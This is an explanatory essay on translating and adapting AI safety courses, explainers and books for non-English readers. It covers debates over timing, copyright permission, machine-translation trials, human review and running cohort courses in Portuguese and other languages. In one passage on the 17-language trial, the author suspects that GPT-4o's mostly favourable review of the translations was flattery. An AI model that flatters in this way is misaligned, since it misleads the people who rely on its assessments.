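# Localizing AI safety courses, explainers and introductory materials for non-English audiences

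## Why English introductions to AI safety are being translated, and the objections

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. Its research is published mostly in English, and the courses, textbooks, videos and popular books that introduce newcomers to it are mostly in English too, even when their makers live outside English-speaking countries. Volunteer and paid translators have produced versions of some of this material in Portuguese, Japanese, German and other languages, and for years they have argued about whether translating it is worthwhile.

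A handful of English works come up again and again as candidates:

- BlueDot Impact runs free online cohort courses, in which a small group reads set material and meets with a facilitator to discuss it. Each takes 25 to 40 hours. The organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and in its description of the *Technical AI Safety* course it calls its courses the main entry point into the field.
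- The online textbook of Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), *AI Safety Atlas*, comes from the French Center for AI Safety. A funding proposal for the *AI Safety Atlas* from about early 2025 gives its length as more than 600 pages and its readership as over 400 students. The book is in English all the same, and French was one of the languages for which the team had found volunteer translators.
- AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site that volunteers build with the YouTube presenter Rob Miles. They planned, in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, to bring in a large audience through Miles's channel.
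- Miles's own videos explain safety research to a general audience, and the channel Rational Animations does the same with animated films.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company step by step as it builds superhuman systems.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a popular book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone.

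Translation changes only the language of an introductory text, while adaptation also changes its content. Localization covers both. For example, an English text may tell its readers that they are rich by world standards, and someone adapting it for a poorer country would have to cut or rewrite that passage. Native-language material has no English original. Osmani (2026) started a weekly Spanish newsletter on AI safety after finding little rigorous material in that language and no official translations of many of the basic texts.

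Most of the debate about translation took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Its funders and volunteers have paid for or produced much of the translated material. The debate was usually about all of the movement's writing, which also covers global poverty, animal welfare and pandemics, so the arguments need some adjusting to apply to AI safety alone.

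### The case for translating

The best-known argument for translation comes from Eli Rose, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on bringing more people into work on global catastrophic risks. In August 2022 Rose published a call for bilingual people to translate web content on AI safety and related subjects, and asked them to think of a translator as "a miniature copy of the author". Rose's example was Nate Soares's essay "On Caring", which took Soares some hours to write and led its readers to act. Rose knew of no French version, and argued that anyone who produced one would reach new readers, though probably fewer than in English, and so achieve some fraction of what Soares achieved.

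Rose thought even that fraction was worth the translator's time, for two reasons. Translating is easier than writing, so someone who could never have written the essay can still spread it. The translator also has hindsight, and can pick the best piece out of ten or a hundred.

Translators can reach more readers per hour of work than authors because they can choose essays that have already succeeded, while authors can't know in advance which of their essays will. In an invented example, an author writes ten essays at 20 hours each. One gets 10,000 readers and the other nine get 500 each, for a total of 14,500 readers in 200 hours, or about 73 an hour. A translator who spends five hours on the successful essay and gets only 1,000 readers reaches 200 an hour. That is less than the author's 500 an hour on the same essay, but far more than the author's average.

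Rose then made two opposing corrections. People who do not speak English find it harder to act on their interest, because so many of the jobs and events are in English-speaking places. But they are also less likely to come across the same ideas elsewhere, so a translator can claim more of the credit for whatever they go on to do. Rose did not quantify either effect. Rose also warned that a translation has to be actively distributed, so the calculation above depends on someone getting it to 1,000 readers.

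Open Philanthropy judged a text's track record partly from a survey in which people credited particular pieces with influencing them or introducing them to the ideas. This weakens the appeal to hindsight, because the existing versions, mostly English, had already reached those people. An essay that worked for them is a reasonable choice for readers in Lyon, but a less certain one for readers in Hanoi.

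A small project in Germany, also in 2022, considered translation from the reader's perspective. Its organiser spent about ten hours a week for three months getting texts translated into German, mainly on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The organiser saw three ways the translations could have an impact.

One reason for translating introductions into German was to improve public perception. A German who searched the web for "longtermism" at the time found two articles in major newspapers, both presenting the idea as unworldly and possibly dangerous, and no explanation by anyone who held it. A sound German text would give journalists something to check against. Translations would also help people find the subject through search. People mostly browse in their own language, so someone curious about AI safety or nuclear risk might land on a German article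 and go on from there. Finally, translations would help build communities, because organisers of local groups find it easier to introduce people to a subject and run a discussion when they have something to hand out.

The organiser was most confident in the first route and thought the other two needed more evidence. The project itself could not provide any, because none of the texts was online yet.

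*Translations in Brazil* (Ramiro, 2023) describes an example of the third, an online course on effective altruism at the Federal University of Uberlândia that did not require students to read English. The organisers first built the programme on a 2015 handbook because nothing newer was available in Portuguese. Ramiro's translations, which Open Philanthropy funded, filled part of the gap. The need for translation was clear because the course already had teachers and students and lacked only up-to-date texts in Portuguese.

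### Todd's case for waiting

Four years before Rose's call, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had urged the opposite in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). He advised people to put off most translation and start by talking in person with a few people who had key expertise. He recommended waiting longer where the language, culture and politics were more distant.

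Todd mainly feared what he called lock-in, where a bad introduction damages every later attempt because articles and websites stay up for years and first impressions are hard to shift. 80,000 Hours had already had this problem in English. Many people still believed that it chiefly recommended "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate the money), although its staff had said many times that this was usually not the best option.

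Todd had spent the previous year studying how effective altruism might fare in China, and used examples from there to show that a first attempt is likely to go wrong. The original Chinese translation of "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. The translation was also obviously foreign and sounded like a political ideology, which the government might not like. One proposed translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. Good Chinese prose relies on historical analogy and old quotations, so Todd suggested quoting Mozi, who wrote about universal concern around 400 BC, where an English author would quote Peter Singer. Few people knew both the ideas and the language well enough to make such choices.

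Todd also thought that many of the English originals were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, then a standard introduction to effective altruism, focused on donations and global health, but Todd and his colleagues had come to think that careers, policy and catastrophic risks mattered more. Translating the book would therefore spread an outdated view of the movement's priorities.

The last reason was that a few committed people could achieve more than a large audience. Todd argued that a highly engaged person might put in ten times the effort, for example by giving away 20% of their income instead of 2%, and might also use that effort ten times as effectively, which would multiply their impact by a hundred. A survey of the movement had found that personal referral brought in more people than any other single route and that the media had played a comparatively small part. Todd therefore proposed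 first building a community of about 100 people, then writing materials for them and testing the materials on them before publishing. Books and podcasts would come out first, and short articles later.

The trouble with *Doing Good Better* was particular to effective altruism, but the difficulty of translating terms also affects AI safety. According to *Translating everything with LLMs*, an account of a machine translation trial, Polish effective altruists had a big debate over how to translate "alignment", the field's term for getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They settled on a word that means roughly "making suitable". AI safety materials probably also go out of date faster than the rest of the movement's writing. Before translating BlueDot's alignment course into Portuguese, Luan Marques warned in *Translation of BlueDot Impact's AI alignment curriculum into Portuguese*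 that frequent updates might make the work superfluous. The warning carries some weight because Marques was asking for money at the time. BlueDot now lists courses in AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity, and none under the old name.

David Moss replied to Todd within a day. Moss pointed out that most of the post was an argument against mass media campaigns, and that a group can translate a text without broadcasting it. Todd replied that in practice people translate things in order to share them widely. Moss knew of several organisers who only wanted texts for their own small groups, and thought those groups would be better off with a few basic translations than struggling through English or going without. Moss also argued that if Todd was worried about ideas being distorted, a faithful translation is safer than asking people around the world to write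 their own versions. That seems right where a good original exists, but it doesn't solve the problem of the Chinese term that sounds like an ideology.

A commenter from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had worked in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd. German publishers had published *Doing Good Better* and Singer's book on effective altruism, while much of the more advanced writing stayed in English. Years later, Germans still thought the movement was about donating or putting Singer's philosophy into practice, and many press articles quoted his views on infanticide. This is the best evidence of lock-in in the discussion, though the commenter said only that the choice of books might have contributed. Another possible reading is that the mistake was stopping after the introductory books.

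An organiser from the Czech Republic drew the opposite lesson in the comments on *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, and described a middle way between mass media and private conversation: a very short message in the press, a few translated articles to lower the barrier, and conferences for the rest. The organiser added that waiting also had drawbacks, since the founders could have been doing machine learning research or starting companies, and the group might have broken up if the delay had been longer. Todd replied that the Czechs had followed much of his advice, since their core members already knew the English-language movement well, and that their report gave no evidence either way on lock-in. Both of his points are fair, though, as the organiser also noted, starting in a small country limits the damage if a group gets things wrong.

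By January 2022, Todd had partly changed his mind. In a comment on the old post, he said its argument still applied to high-stakes countries with larger cultural differences, naming China, Russia and the Arabic-speaking countries, but that it might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer ones. Expansion into new languages now seemed a higher priority to him. He still thought the ideal was to build a capable native-language team and then invest heavily in it, rather than rush into piecemeal efforts.

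Rose's call came seven months later and cited this change of view. Rose wrote that Open Philanthropy would be cautious about languages where politics made outreach risky, but that this was no reason to keep waiting in French, Spanish or Japanese. In 2018 Todd had listed Japanese, along with Chinese, Russian and Arabic, among the languages that should wait longest. Todd was ranking languages mostly by cultural distance and Rose mostly by political danger, and Japan is culturally distant but politically safe. Neither offered evidence about Japanese readers. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy named Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese as the languages it was most keen to fund, because few people had applied to work in them. The EA Forum's *Translation* page lists dozens of translated texts that a Japanese group posted from that summer on, several of them about AI risk. Nobody has reported whether those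 texts locked anything in.

Open Philanthropy later moved partway towards Todd's model. In November 2023 it stopped funding part-time translators and asked for full-time teams, though it said the reason was a shortage of staff, not doubts about the translations.

### Readers who already know English

Another objection is that the people most likely to take up AI safety are well-educated students and professionals, most of whom can read English.

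Ramiro, who had just spent months translating, largely accepted this. He thought most potential recruits in Brazil read English well enough, except some high-school students. A Chinese reader commented on Todd's post that the first groups in China would very likely consist of elite students and urban professionals who would have no trouble with English materials. Renan Araujo, who decided on a small grant for Marques, expected Brazilian students to have no trouble either. He partly changed his mind after seeing a survey of a study group in Rio de Janeiro, in which eight of the twelve regulars thought they would understand the course better in Portuguese.

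Ramiro answered that people who can read English don't necessarily choose to. Friends, personal interests and recommendation systems mostly lead people to material in their own language, so a translation can get attention that an English page would not. This is one organiser's opinion, offered without data, but it fits how people ordinarily come across things. Someone who can follow a technical paper in English may still get the news, and most videos, in Portuguese.

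The force of the objection depends on what the translation is for, and people who argue about it often have different purposes in mind.

The objection is strong if the purpose is to recruit researchers, who will have to work in English sooner or later because the papers, the jobs and most of their colleagues' work are in English. A translation can introduce them to the field earlier, perhaps at an age when their English is still poor, and make a hard text easier to learn from, but it can't take them much further. Translation errors also do the most harm to these readers. In the discussion under *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content*, one participant worried that translation would garble fine distinctions that even native speakers miss. Someone replied that this would indeed be bad for a young researcher trying to understand an article in depth, but that it mattered less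 for someone who only wanted the general picture.

The case for translating material for officials is mixed. *Translating everything with LLMs* gives three reasons to reach them: the European Union is passing major legislation on AI, companies in several countries control essential steps in making chips, and the United Nations can at least draw attention to the issue. The trial covered 17 languages, chosen roughly for a country's place in the chip supply chain, its seat on the UN Security Council or its military spending within NATO. These criteria put Dutch, Danish and Latvian on the list despite their relatively few speakers. Dutch and Danish officials mostly read English very well, so the argument for translation is again that it attracts attention, since a minister's adviser is more likely to pick up what the national press is discussing.

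The objection hardly applies to the general public, because most people in most countries cannot comfortably read a long argument in English. A participant in the discussion of automatic translation said that they currently depend on local elites to decide which ideas deserve attention. A Dutch reader, for example, could learn about *AI 2027* from a summary that someone local had chosen to write. A different doubt is whether informing a small public achieves anything. The example in that discussion was Lithuania, whose voters cannot put pressure on the politicians who might slow the race to build more powerful AI. But Lithuania does vote on European law, and the same participant thought translation had become so cheap that even a modest benefit would justify it.

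Hadiya Usman, who works with health agencies and ministries in northern Nigeria, has made the fullest case for reaching the public. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* (Usman, 2026) describes how she translated an awareness flyer into Hausa, which has over 60 million native speakers, for display in schools and community spaces. She needed a whole sentence to explain "deepfake" and found no equivalent, not even a borrowed word, for "prompt" in the sense of an instruction to an AI system. She could not keep the English terms because the flyer had to make sense at a glance to a fourteen-year-old in a school corridor in Gombe.

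Todd's warning applies more strongly here than to researchers, who can always go back to the English. The readers who most need a translation are the least able to notice a bad one, and a word on a school wall may be the first they see for the concept. Usman used approximations and borrowed words where she had to, and reports that the meaning was often lost. She still concluded that translation shouldn't wait, and she wants AI safety organisations to pay for careful work out of their safety budgets instead of treating it as an extra for the communications team.

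## How a text is chosen, cleared for use and translated

For the kind of careful translation Usman asks for, someone has to choose the text, get permission to use it, draft the translation, find a reviewer who knows the subject, and publish the result where readers will come across it. The fullest accounts of these steps come from effective altruism projects in Portuguese and German in 2022, which covered AI safety among other subjects. Since then, software has greatly reduced the work of drafting but has helped much less with the other steps.

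### Choosing the text

The German organiser started with general introductions to longtermism and then needed an article on each of the main risks. For most of these risks, the organiser picked the profile on the 80,000 Hours website as the most thorough introduction available. The profile on catastrophic biological risks later caused a lot of work.

A group of volunteers who run a Portuguese-language effective altruism site used different criteria. They had translated almost 400 posts since 2015. They looked for short introductions that take 6 to 12 minutes to read, on a rotating set of causes. They doubted that a small team could ever translate enough on one technical subject for someone who speaks only Portuguese to become an AI expert, unless the team neglected everything else. So they chose pieces that might motivate readers to go on to fuller sources by themselves.

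In Brazil, Ramiro planned to translate a newer edition of the movement's handbook, the syllabus of its introductory course and a page of resources. He had to change his plans because some of this was already online in Portuguese, though it took a lot of work to find out which parts. Other pieces were out of date or needed permission. He then hired a search engine specialist, who advised him on which subjects would attract readers. Partly because of this advice, about 20,000 of the project's 56,000 words went into a glossary of the movement's topics.

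Ramiro's group also had the bad luck to finish a Portuguese page on the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing just before 80,000 Hours made major changes to its own site. Rose's advice to translate what has already succeeded carries this risk, because a text can become outdated while translators wait to see whether it succeeds. Tlön's Spanish library began with the classics but, according to *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net*, now prioritizes recent pieces and tries to publish them within a week of the English. AI safety probably needs both policies, because a forecast such as *AI 2027* is of most interest in the months after it appears, while an explanation of why an AI system might resist being switched off stays useful for years.

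### Getting permission

Anyone who publishes a translation needs the copyright owner's consent, even if the original is free to read online. For seven years, the Portuguese volunteers credited the author and linked to the source but did not ask for consent, partly because they felt they belonged to the same international team and partly because they were working in their spare time. During the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, they also felt the information was urgent. Some of the authors they told afterwards were pleased, and a few linked to the Portuguese version.

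By 2022 the volunteers were less comfortable with this. They described a frustrating choice between translating illegally and not translating at all, because people and organisations too often refused permission or did not answer in time. They also sympathised with authors, who may agree to have an article in the movement's handbook and then get separate requests from French, Spanish, German and Chinese translators, plus two more for Brazilian and European Portuguese.

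Ramiro asked for permission, having heard of people who received demands for payment over texts or pictures they had posted years earlier. Asking took longer than he had expected. He gives the example of a translator who wanted to use a text from the latest handbook. Its author replied that the text had first appeared on a former employer's blog, so the translator had to ask the employer. The employer refused, saying that the post was rather old, that its views had changed and that it did not recommend a translation. The translator learned something useful about the text, which English-speaking newcomers were still reading in the handbook. When Ramiro's site could not get permission, it published a commentary with excerpts instead, which he believed was fair use.

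The Portuguese volunteers suggested that every text should carry one of four labels:

- **Permission for any translation.** Anyone may translate the text, as under an open licence.
- **Individual translation permission.** Translators have to ask each time. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had this policy and usually answered quickly.
- **Translation permission unknown.** Nobody has asked, or the author has not replied.
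- **Translation unauthorised.** The owner forbids it. The volunteers' example was the news site Vox, which does not let individuals translate and repost its articles.

They wanted a full-time coordinator to keep the labels in a public spreadsheet and pass on requests. They also wanted each English post to link to its translations, so that two people would not unknowingly translate the same post.

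The EA Forum solved part of the problem more simply by requiring authors, since 1 December 2022, to release new posts under the Creative Commons Attribution licence. This lets anyone translate, adapt or sell the text, provided they credit the author, indicate any changes and avoid implying the author's endorsement. The staff first proposed a version that excluded commercial use, but users persuaded them to drop the restriction. Ramiro, a translator, called the policy one of the movement's major achievements of the year and said other translators would know he was serious.

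Posts from before that date kept their old terms unless the author added a notice, and linking to an article in a Forum post does not put that article under the licence. One commenter thought it unfair that the movement's organisations, including 80,000 Hours, still reserved all rights on their websites while expecting everyone else to give theirs up. Ben West, who had announced the change, replied that the introductory essays on the movement's main site would also come under the licence, but that many authors had to agree first.

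These gaps matter for AI safety because most of the works people want to translate are books, courses and videos that were never on the Forum. Translating a course takes more permission requests because its readings have many different owners. Open Philanthropy left books out of its 2022 call for translators because a translator cannot work on one without involving the publisher.

Organisations that translate their own writing avoid the problem. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems, has its own localization system for its website and a *Localization (L10n) Developer Guide* for the programmers who work on it. A 2026 website, *Democratising access to the world's best ideas*, does roughly what the Portuguese volunteers used to do. It credits the author and offers to take a translation down if it causes trouble. This is fast, and many authors who write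 to warn the public will welcome it, but a group that builds a course on such a translation may lose access to it later.

### Who writes the draft

Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether translators need to belong to the movement. Its intern Guille Costa supervised a few professionals from outside the movement and a few bilingual members as they translated into Portuguese, then judged the translations without knowing who had written each one. The best work from each group was about equally good on average. Open Philanthropy said this was weak evidence because the sample was small and there was only one judge. The comparison also covered only the best work from each group, so it doesn't show whether hiring a professional is generally safer than using a volunteer.

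Open Philanthropy preferred applicants who would supervise professional translators over those who would translate everything themselves. The supervisor would try several translators on short tasks, keep the good ones and review their work, so that one person who knew the subject could check the work of several who did not. Ramiro similarly began with many translators, including two companies, found that their prices and quality varied, and ended up with a few he trusted. The German organiser also advised paying trained translators, because volunteers needed more managing, were less reliable and produced worse texts.

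The German organiser tested whether a project needs a translator at all by comparing a raw machine translation with one that a translator had made with the machine's help. The translator's version was easy to recognise and much better. The comparison was small and informal and used 2022 software, and the organiser warned that the result might differ in other languages. The practical argument for using a translator was that a better draft leaves the reviewer less to do.

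An older Brazilian guide to DeepL, a machine translation service, describes how one person can translate a document and check the result. The user uploads the document, corrects the draft that DeepL returns, and translates doubtful phrases back into the original language to see whether they still make sense. The guide says that errors are fairly easy to spot for someone who knows both languages and the subject well enough, and tells people who cannot read the target language to ask for help.

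### Keeping to one set of terms

Translators who work on the same site need a shared glossary so that they use the same term for the same idea. The volunteers translating into Portuguese built theirs up over the years, and one editor revised every translation to keep the terms consistent. Their work was harder because Brazil and Portugal use different words. Seven billion, for example, is "7 bilhões" in Brazil and "7 mil milhões" in Portugal. The volunteers kept each translation in the variety its translator had used, looked for phrasing that would not sound odd in the other country, and added the other country's word in brackets where nothing else worked.

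A list of important effective altruism terms was already circulating among translators, but the German organiser thought a glossary settling translations for about 25 of them, including "AI alignment", was probably enough. The organiser recommended looking for a word in the existing literature before inventing one. For "longtermism", the organiser held a small competition and then surveyed Germans on which suggestion they preferred.

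### Seventeen languages for 45 dollars

In 2025 *Translating everything with LLMs* tested how much of this work a language model could do. It tried Claude Sonnet 4 on *Keep the Future Human*, a fairly long, jargon-heavy essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The whole trial cost about $45, including having an AI write the program that ran it.

The program first had the model read the entire essay and write a short summary and a glossary with a translation for each important term. The model then translated the essay one chapter at a time, using the same summary and glossary so that every chapter had the same context and terminology. Finally, the program joined the chapters together.

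The glossary worked in most languages. The model's word for "alignment" usually matched the one in that language's Wikipedia, if there was an entry, and in Dutch and German it kept the English word. In Polish it used "wyrównanie", which means levelling or evening out. The term Polish effective altruists had settled on was in the model's glossary as a second choice, but the model never used it. In Danish it switched between the English term and a Danish one, so it didn't follow its own glossary consistently. The trial's author suggested that people write the glossary instead, since they would only have to do it once per language and every later translation could use it.

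The essay's central definition caused a different problem. It reinterprets the letters of AGI as three properties, high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues from the combination. The model translated the three properties correctly into every language shown here, but the initials survived only in French:

| Language | The three properties | Initials |
|---|---|---|
| English | Autonomy, Generality, Intelligence | A-G-I |
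| French | Autonomie, Généralité, Intelligence | A-G-I |
| Dutch | Autonomie, Algemene toepasbaarheid, Intelligentie | A-A-I |
| Polish | Autonomii, Ogólności, Inteligencji | A-O-I |

Elsewhere in the essay the model mostly left "AGI" in English, so a Dutch reader sees an abbreviation and then a definition that does not match it. Two models kept the G by using the Dutch word "Generaliteit" when the author asked them to translate the essay's diagram, but it sounds unnatural. A Polish reader who checked the text found "A-O-I" weird and wanted some link to the English abbreviation. A human translator would probably give the English words once in brackets. A glossary that lists only single terms would not catch the mismatch, because each of the three words is correct on its own.

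Some translations also broke off in the middle because the author had limited each chapter to about 16,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The same text needs far more tokens in some languages than in others. The first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,464 in Spanish, 2,541 in Arabic and 3,309 in Greek. Raising the limit or splitting the chapters fixes this easily, but someone first has to notice that the end is missing, and they may not be able to read the language.

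The author knew Dutch well and Spanish a little, and asked friends to assess the Polish, French and Greek translations. The Polish reader thought the text pretty good and quite readable, although it had turned "closing the gates to AGI" into something closer to "closing the gates for AGI". The French reader said the content was there but unpleasant to read, and expected to be able to tell that a machine had translated it. The Greek reader found the translation accurate but word-for-word, with idioms that no Greek would use. The author found the Dutch fine but clunky, and had adjusted the instructions to improve it. These checks covered four of the seventeen languages. For the other thirteen, the main check was a review by another model, GPT-4o. Its reviews always included criticisms but rated the translations mostly fine, which the author suspected was flattery.

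Around the same time, a user of the forum LessWrong asked why nobody had machine-translated all the writing on AI alignment. The user thought it 45% likely that this was a good idea people weren't acting on, and 35% likely that people were already doing it out of public view. In their experience, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, translated too literally by default and occasionally left a word untranslated, but better instructions mostly solved both problems.

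The replies were more useful on how to check a translation than on why so few existed. One participant proposed translating a text into Dutch and back into English to see what got lost, but pointed out that this could make the model look better than it is, because it had probably seen the English original in training. The questioner had asked a Dutch-speaking colleague, who found some problems but was basically satisfied. The participant then suggested a harder test, in which the readers know no English and don't know that the text is a translation. Bilingual readers can unconsciously repair a bad sentence by guessing the English behind it, which the intended readers can't do. All four verdicts in the 17-language trial came from people who could read English, so the trial may have made the translations look clearer than they are.

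Nobody in the discussion found a decisive reason against machine translation. In the trial, the shortage seems to have been of people who could read the translations properly, since its author found them for fewer than a quarter of the languages.

### What newer models do better

Models have improved a good deal since Claude Sonnet 4. Two studies from 2026 give an idea of what is left for people to do, though neither used texts about AI safety.

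The first is about style, the main complaint in 2025. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translate the openings of 15 recent novels from French, Polish and Japanese into English. One model wrote guidelines on tone and terminology, the other translated in sections, and both then reviewed the text and sent weak parts back for revision. Fifteen keen readers compared the results with the published human translations. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 short passages. For whole excerpts of about 30 pages, they preferred it 19 times out of 30, which could be chance. They correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 guesses.

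This is much better than "soulless", but these models handle English best, and a Greek or Hausa version would probably fare worse. The machine's quality varied more within a single book than the human translators' did, so a reviewer who samples two good pages may miss a bad one. Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including models acting as judges, rated the machine's version higher, contrary to the readers' judgment. GPT-4o's favourable assessment in the 17-language trial is therefore weak evidence.

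The second study, the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), covers the mistakes that remain. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages from volunteers, who had to find inputs that at least eight of ten translation systems got wrong. Each example comes with rules that a good translation must satisfy. On a selection of the hardest examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40%, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third and Google Translate under 4%. Because the volunteers chose examples that defeat the models, these figures don't measure how often a model goes wrong on an ordinary essay. The mistakes involve metaphors, words with several meanings, cultural references and wordplay like the A-G-I definition. AI safety texts often mention papers, and in one example, an English invitation to submit a "paper" to a workshop, most models used "Papier", the German word for the material.

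Zouhar and colleagues also gave models the rules before translation, which raised the average pass rate from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 13%. So the models could usually translate correctly once someone had pointed out the difficulty, but they seldom identified it themselves. The increase is less surprising given that many of the rules contained the answer. But a glossary contains answers too, which is a good reason to have people write it before the model starts, instead of leaving it to the model as the 2025 trial did.

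Some projects now have people review machine-drafted translations. One of them, *Democratising access to the world's best ideas*, uses GPT-5.2 for its drafts. It offers Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening", a warning about AI for readers outside the technology industry, in English and 12 other languages, including Iban and Kadazan Dusun, which are spoken in Borneo. Human review matters most in languages like these, because models have had so little text to learn them from, but competent reviewers who also know the subject must be very hard to find.

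### Review by someone who knows the subject

Proofreading took more time than anything else in the German project, and the organiser thought only people inside the movement could do it. A professional translator can write good German but may not know the subject well enough to tell whether the content is still correct. For example, the translator of the 80,000 Hours profile on biological risks had no background in the life sciences, and the organiser had to make significant changes to most of the translation. Translations of texts that were mainly about the movement's ideas went better, and the organiser thought professionals usually understood those ideas well enough.

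For scientific texts, the organiser recommended a translator or proofreader with a background in the field, or an agency that specialises in it. Otherwise one or two people have to make all the expert corrections, which creates a backlog of drafts. The organiser had also ordered translations from the *Most Important Century* series, in which Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this century decisive for humanity. When the organiser reported on the project, some of these translations were finished but still needed a proofreader, so cheaper drafts would only have added to the backlog.

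*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people judge machine translations, helps to explain why review is so slow. Thirteen professional translators reviewed eight Russian translations of each English text, one by a person and seven by the best systems of 2024. Judges in a large annual competition had already marked the same translations, spending a median of 34 seconds per paragraph and finding 0.65 errors in each. The professionals spent more than six minutes per paragraph and found 4.66 errors. The additional errors were not all minor, as the number of serious errors found per paragraph rose from 0.22 to 1.74.

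Popov and colleagues also tested a middle group of native Russian speakers with advanced English who weren't required to have translation training. These judges used the same simple marking method as the competition, took about two and a half minutes and found 3.34 errors. So who reviews a translation and how long they spend on it seem to matter more than the marking method. A bilingual volunteer who reads slowly can catch most of what a professional would, at least in general texts.

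The professionals were slowest on news articles, at about 14 minutes per paragraph. At that pace, a single reviewer would need about 22 hours for the study's 94 news paragraphs, which are roughly the length of one long essay. Ordinary proofreading is quicker, since these judges also had to classify and grade each error, but a reviewer who finishes a long article in an hour is probably missing a lot. The best systems may already be more accurate than the human translator, though less fluent, which fits the verdicts of the Greek and French readers in 2025. If so, the remaining errors of meaning are few and scattered, and a reviewer has to compare every sentence with the English to find them.

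Reviewers also need to know what they may change. The Portuguese volunteers had a strict rule against changing the content, because they considered it a serious mistake for a translator to alter what the author said and turn out to be wrong. If the author was wrong, they thought translating the text had perhaps been a mistake. This rule keeps reviewers from rewriting the argument, but it also keeps them from changing an example that makes no sense in Brazil.

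### Publishing it

The German organiser considered publication extremely important but had not reached that stage. He or she was looking for someone who understood web design, search engines and the subjects. The files from the 17-language trial went onto GitHub, a code-sharing site where few members of the public would go to read an essay.

The Portuguese volunteers organised publication better than the others because they already ran a site. They kept the original's links and notes, translated its graphics, added pictures and posted something every week. They announced new posts in Facebook groups and a quarterly newsletter. They kept this up even after the team shrank from seven translators to two. Ramiro passed his finished texts to a colleague in São Paulo who ran another site. He chose that site partly for convenience, partly to build up the Brazilian community, and partly because it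 barely showed up in Google searches, while the volunteers' site was already well established.

Automatic translation would make it possible to publish far more than two people can review. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a forum where everyone writes and reads in their own language, with a note on each translated post that names the source language and links to the original. Such a note would also be useful on reviewed translations, because readers would know that an odd sentence may be the translator's fault, and those who know some English could check the original.

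## Courses and textbooks

Unlike an essay, a cohort course needs a group that meets every week and someone to lead it. At BlueDot Impact, participants read for two or three hours a week, then spend two hours discussing the material online in groups of about eight. Most of its courses last five weeks, or five days in an intensive version. Translating the readings for a course like this takes a lot of work, but in Brazil keeping groups together was harder.

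### What a course needs besides readings

BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) lists the materials the organisation shares with groups that want to teach its courses themselves. Besides reading lists, these include exercises, sample answers, discussion documents, templates for facilitators and session plans for training facilitators. A group working in another language has to translate these too, or rely on facilitators who can improvise from the English.

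Such facilitators are probably scarce in most languages, because they have to know the subject well enough to answer questions in a language that may have no settled word for "alignment". A course for 40 people in groups of eight needs five of them. The organisers of the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a course on improving the long-term future, report 173 trained facilitators and more than 1,000 participants over eleven rounds of AI safety courses, or roughly one facilitator for every six participants.

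Organisers also have to recruit more people than they expect to keep. AI Safety Collab, a programme of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), lets local groups run the same introductory course together. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* reports a completion rate of 54% for recent rounds, while AI Safety Collab reported 63% when it invited organisers for summer 2025. In AIS Collab Germany's 2023 and 2024 rounds, about half the participants stayed engaged throughout. At 54%, a group of eight ends with four or five people. A programme with only one group in its language can't merge shrunken groups as a large English programme can.

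Most programmes also issue a certificate, which gives students something to show an employer and a reason to finish.

Some organisers outside the English-speaking world translate the whole curriculum. Others keep the English readings and discuss them in the local language, which saves months of work but excludes people with weak English. A few design their own course, often at a university, where students and lecturers are already available.

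### A whole curriculum in Portuguese

The best-documented translation of a whole course comes from Brazil. Marques translated most of BlueDot's governance curriculum with Fernando Moreno, who runs the Brazilian website 80.000 Horas, and a study group at the University of São Paulo's Ribeirão Preto campus used the translation. Marques then proposed to translate the alignment curriculum. University groups would study it, and Brazilian effective altruists would launch an online course on governance and eventually teach the alignment curriculum online too.

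The alignment curriculum consisted of 64 pieces by many authors, about 177,000 words in total. BlueDot agreed to the translation, but it did not own most of the readings, so Marques also had to ask the authors for permission. He reported that 57 pieces had either an author's consent or a suitable licence and that he was still waiting to hear about 8, though these add up to 65. Either way, he had permission for almost nine-tenths of the pieces and mentioned no refusals. The volunteers who ran the older Portuguese site had found authors much less responsive.

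His main evidence of demand was the Rio de Janeiro survey that partly changed Araujo's mind. The study group met at the Getúlio Vargas Foundation, a university, and its members had chosen to take the alignment course in English with machine translation. Of the 12 regulars, four said translated material would improve their understanding by 50%, and another four said by 10%. If the remaining four expected no benefit, the average expected improvement is 20%.

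The students were guessing, because they had not yet seen the translation, and nobody seems to have tested them afterwards. But the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the course was in English, so it may understate the need among Brazilian students in general. Marques warned that the result might not apply to people who would take an online course, in which case the translation might make little difference to them.

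He expected the work to take two to three months, and a small grant paid for part of his time. He drafted the text mostly with ChatGPT, along with Google's translator and DeepL, then corrected it. The software impressed him, but it used terms inconsistently and had trouble with idioms, complicated grammar and context. Most of the English subtitles for the course's videos were too badly put together for machine translation, so he translated these largely by hand.

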